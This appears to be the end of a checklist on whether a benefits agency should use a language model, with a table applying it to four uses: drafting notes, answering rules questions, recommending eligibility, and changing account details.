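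7. Has someone measured the errors that remain after these checks, on real cases, and found them below a limit set in advance? If no, run the model only in a trial that affects nobody.
8. Do people suffer fewer serious errors than they would under the best available alternative? If no, use the alternative.

| Use at the benefits agency | Deciding answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Drafting internal notes | No to questions 1 to 4 | Use the model; the author rereads the notes |
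| (b) Answering questions about the rules | Yes to 2 for appeal deadlines; for questions about a customer's own claim, yes to 4 and no to 5 | Use it for general information, with a notice; take deadlines from a table and send personal questions to staff |
| (c) Recommending who is eligible | Yes to 2 for the income calculation; yes to 4 for the rest | Use it only if the agency can answer yes to questions 5 to 8 |
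| (d) Open assistant that can change account details | Yes to 3 | Do not use it as designed; let it explain and fill in the web form, whose own checks control the change |

The result for (c) depends on the agency's budget as well as on the model. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the agency has paid for only two, the answer to question 6 is no, even if the model has a good test score.
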